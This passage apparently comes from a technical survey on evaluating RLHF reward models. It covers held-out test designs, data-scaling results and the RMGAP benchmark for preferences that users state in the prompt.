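| All pairs with responses from some language models | Users and topics | Reliance on familiar writing styles |
| A whole dataset | Possibly very little | Habits learned from one way of collecting data |

For a chatbot with many new users, holding out users is usually the most realistic of these tests. It does not check for artefacts in the responses, because the same language models may have written the responses in both the training and test sets. Holding out response models does check for them. If only one language model is held out, each test pair will usually compare its response with one in a familiar style. If accuracy falls only where users chose the unfamiliar model's response, that is good evidence that the reward model prefers familiar styles. Holding out two or more models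 also provides some pairs in which both styles are new.

A reward model can improve on the dataset it was trained on without improving on others. Shen and colleagues found that each doubling of the SafeRLHF safety dataset added 2.4 to 4.7 percentage points of accuracy on held-out pairs from the same source. On RewardBench, more data often made no difference and sometimes made performance worse, and 10,000 SafeRLHF pairs gave better results than 140,000 pairs from Anthropic's HH dataset. In the *Beyond the Binary* test, the ordinary reward model's correlation with estimated preferences was 0.73 on familiar datasets and 0.38 on unfamiliar ones.

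Holding out annotators is the most direct test of whether a model has learned how a population divides. Kohli trained classifiers on labels from 80 of the 100 annotators and compared their predictions with the labels of the other 20, and the advantage of soft labels remained. A similar test for reward models would need many more annotators per pair than most preference datasets have, but only for the test set. The developer could then also report accuracy separately for people in the majority and in the minority, which would expose a model that reaches 70% overall while matching none of the minority's choices.

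### Preferences stated in the prompt

In *RMGAP*, Zhou and Li (2026) test a different kind of generalisation: whether a reward model changes its ranking when the user says what they want. Their benchmark has 1,097 instances covering chat, writing, reasoning and safety. Each instance has four responses to the same basic request, written by language models to differ in how formal, concise, technical, objective and structured they are.

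For each response, a language model then wrote a prompt that made that response the most suitable of the four. In one instance, the request is to define armed robbery. A short, formal response goes with a prompt that asks for a precise legal definition, and a long, casual one goes with a prompt about a safety workshop for teenagers. Each prompt also has two paraphrases, so each instance has 12 prompts. Other language models checked the quality of the data, and the researchers inspected a random 20% of the instances.

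Zhou and Li's scores depend on a feature of this design: every pair of responses appears with one prompt that favours the first and another that favours the second. A reward model that ignores the prompt and always prefers the longer response will therefore get exactly half of the pairs right, and will pick the best of the four responses 25% of the time.

Zhou and Li tested 24 reward models and other scoring methods. An eight-billion-parameter Skywork model was the most accurate on pairs of responses, at 69.97%. Its accuracy was about 73% for chat and safety, 68% for writing and 66% for reasoning. The highest accuracy for picking the right response out of four was 49.27%. A Llama-based reward model from the Tulu 3 project got 62.7% of the pairs right, compared with 55.4% for a DPO model of the same size and family.

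Zhou and Li also measured how often a model ranked all four responses in the same order for all three wordings of a prompt. This consistency score means little by itself, because a reward model that ignored the prompt would be perfectly consistent. They found that scalar reward models generally combined accuracy and consistency better than language models acting as judges.

The results show that current reward models often miss preferences that users have stated. They do not measure how well the models handle unstated disagreement, because each RMGAP prompt is meant to have one right answer. The labels also come from how the researchers built the data, not from the choices of the people whose tastes the prompts describe. A reward model with a perfect score would rate the short necklace answer higher when a user asks for brevity, but it still could not reliably predict which answer a user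 prefers when the user only asks whether to buy gold or silver.
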